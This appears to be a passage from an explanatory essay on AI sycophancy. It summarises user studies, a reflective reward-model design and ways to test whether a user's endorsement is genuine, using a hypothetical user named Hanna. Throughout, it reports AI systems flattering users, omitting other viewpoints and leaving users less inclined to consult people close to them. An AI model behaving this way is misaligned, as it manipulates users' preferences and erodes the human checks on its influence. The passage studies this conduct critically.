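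Cheng and colleagues had no neutral AI for comparison, so some of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of being told they are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, and choose which they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. They more often cited feeling understood and the ease of the conversation, while those who chose the challenging AI more often cited the objectivity of its advice.

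In another of their studies, 1,364 people either used no AI or discussed personal matters with one of the three AIs every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it over time, so a developer who asked them about this each week would have seen steadily better results. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). When Ibrahim and colleagues asked a different group what they wanted, people said that emotional support from friends and family mattered far more to them than emotional support from AI. This stated preference did not favor the sycophantic AI, even though people's choices did.

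### Reflection before rating

If quick approval is easy to win, a natural remedy is to have people think before they answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this to produce a reward model for each user. A reward model is a program that scores an AI agent's behavior so that developers can train the agent.

In their first study, 21 people watched a blue agent gather apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. They had to teach the system what they meant by "respectful" behavior. The process had four steps:

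1. The system sorted recordings of the agent into groups of similar behavior and showed the user a typical example from each. The user said whether it was respectful and why.
2. A language model guessed which features the user was relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. The user explained which of these mattered.
3. If this changed the user's idea of respect, they went back and revised their answers. Seven people did.
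4. The system then found the recording it was least sure about and asked the user to explain that one too.

The system measures uncertainty as 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.2. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.9, and the user's explanation is much more useful. The finished reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and uses it to classify new behavior.

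Each participant then labeled 50 new recordings, and Blair and colleagues tested how well the reward model predicted these unseen labels. Its accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue and about 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when someone was bound to be hurt, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. The method's main advantage is that it needs few examples. With 30 examples from each person, an ordinary neural network reached 79% in the second study, though only 59% in the first.

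The accuracy figures show that the system predicted people's answers better after the dialogue, but not that the dialogue brought people closer to what they had valued all along. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their definition of respect. The suggestions probably helped some of them notice something they did care about. Others may have adopted a suggestion because it was in front of them. In both cases, correctly predicting the revised definition would count toward the reward model's accuracy.

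### Testing whether an endorsement is genuine

An endorsement seems more likely to be genuine if the person is informed and under no pressure, sticks with it over time, and would probably have reached it without the system. Developers can measure each of these to some extent.

An assistant can most easily check whether someone is informed when there are facts to know. Before Hanna signs up for a year of vocabulary lessons, the assistant could ask her to say in her own words what they cost and how much time they take. Checking whether she has considered what matters is harder. In Cheng's experiments, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users could know every fact about a quarrel without having heard the other side.

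Developers can search transcripts for pressure, such as threats, guilt or false urgency. Sharma's classifier shows that similar automated ratings are feasible, since more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But flattery works without threats, and most of the users Sharma and colleagues describe had asked for the AI's verdict. The absence of pressure is therefore only a minimum condition for real endorsement.

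Stability is the simplest to measure, because the developer only has to ask again. It is good evidence if the assistant has stopped influencing the person in the meantime. If Hanna has heard every day how gifted she is at vocabulary, her enthusiasm in March adds little to the evidence from February. It would be better to ask again once the assistant hasn't raised the subject for a few weeks. A change of mind doesn't prove that the earlier view was false, since Hanna may have learned something.

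The remaining test, whether the endorsement would have arisen anyway, is the most informative. For now, developers can apply it only to groups, and they would have to assign people at random to different versions of an assistant, as Kirk and colleagues did. Suppose there are three groups of 1,000 users. The assistant never mentions learning music to the first group, mentions it once without praise to the second, and praises it every week to the third. If 200, 260 and 340 users respectively later say that music matters to them, the plain mention accounts for about 60 endorsements and the praise for about 80 more.

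The 60 may have discovered something they love. There is more reason to doubt the endorsement of the 80, because they needed repeated praise. But we can't tell from the trial who belongs to either group, so if Hanna is one of the 340, nobody can say whether she would have valued music without the praise.

If the assistant tried to fill this gap by helping Hanna think it over, it would choose the questions, the examples and the alternatives, and would summarize her answers, all of which could influence her conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before any reflection there is a 50% chance that her endorsement is genuine. If a guided conversation leads 90% of people with a genuine endorsement to confirm it, but also 80% of the others, a "yes" from Hanna raises the chance only to 53%. If a talk with a frank friend would get a "yes" from the same 90% but from only 30% of the others,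 her "yes" raises the chance to 75%. Reflection that leads nearly everyone to say "yes" is therefore weak evidence of genuine endorsement, however thoughtful it feels.

A second AI system would be a useful check only if it did not share the first one's faults, and Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in all 11 models they tested. People are a better check, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants felt less need to talk the matter through with someone close to them. An assistant can therefore make users feel less need for the best check on its influence, even if it never discourages them from talking to others.

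The best evidence about an individual may be what she said before the assistant had a chance to influence her. Hanna brought up the cello herself in January and rented one without prompting. If she keeps playing through a month in which the assistant never mentions it, there is little reason to think the assistant produced her interest. The assistant has no such evidence about the vocabulary lessons, which were its own idea, so it should be much slower to treat her enthusiasm for them as a reason to offer more.
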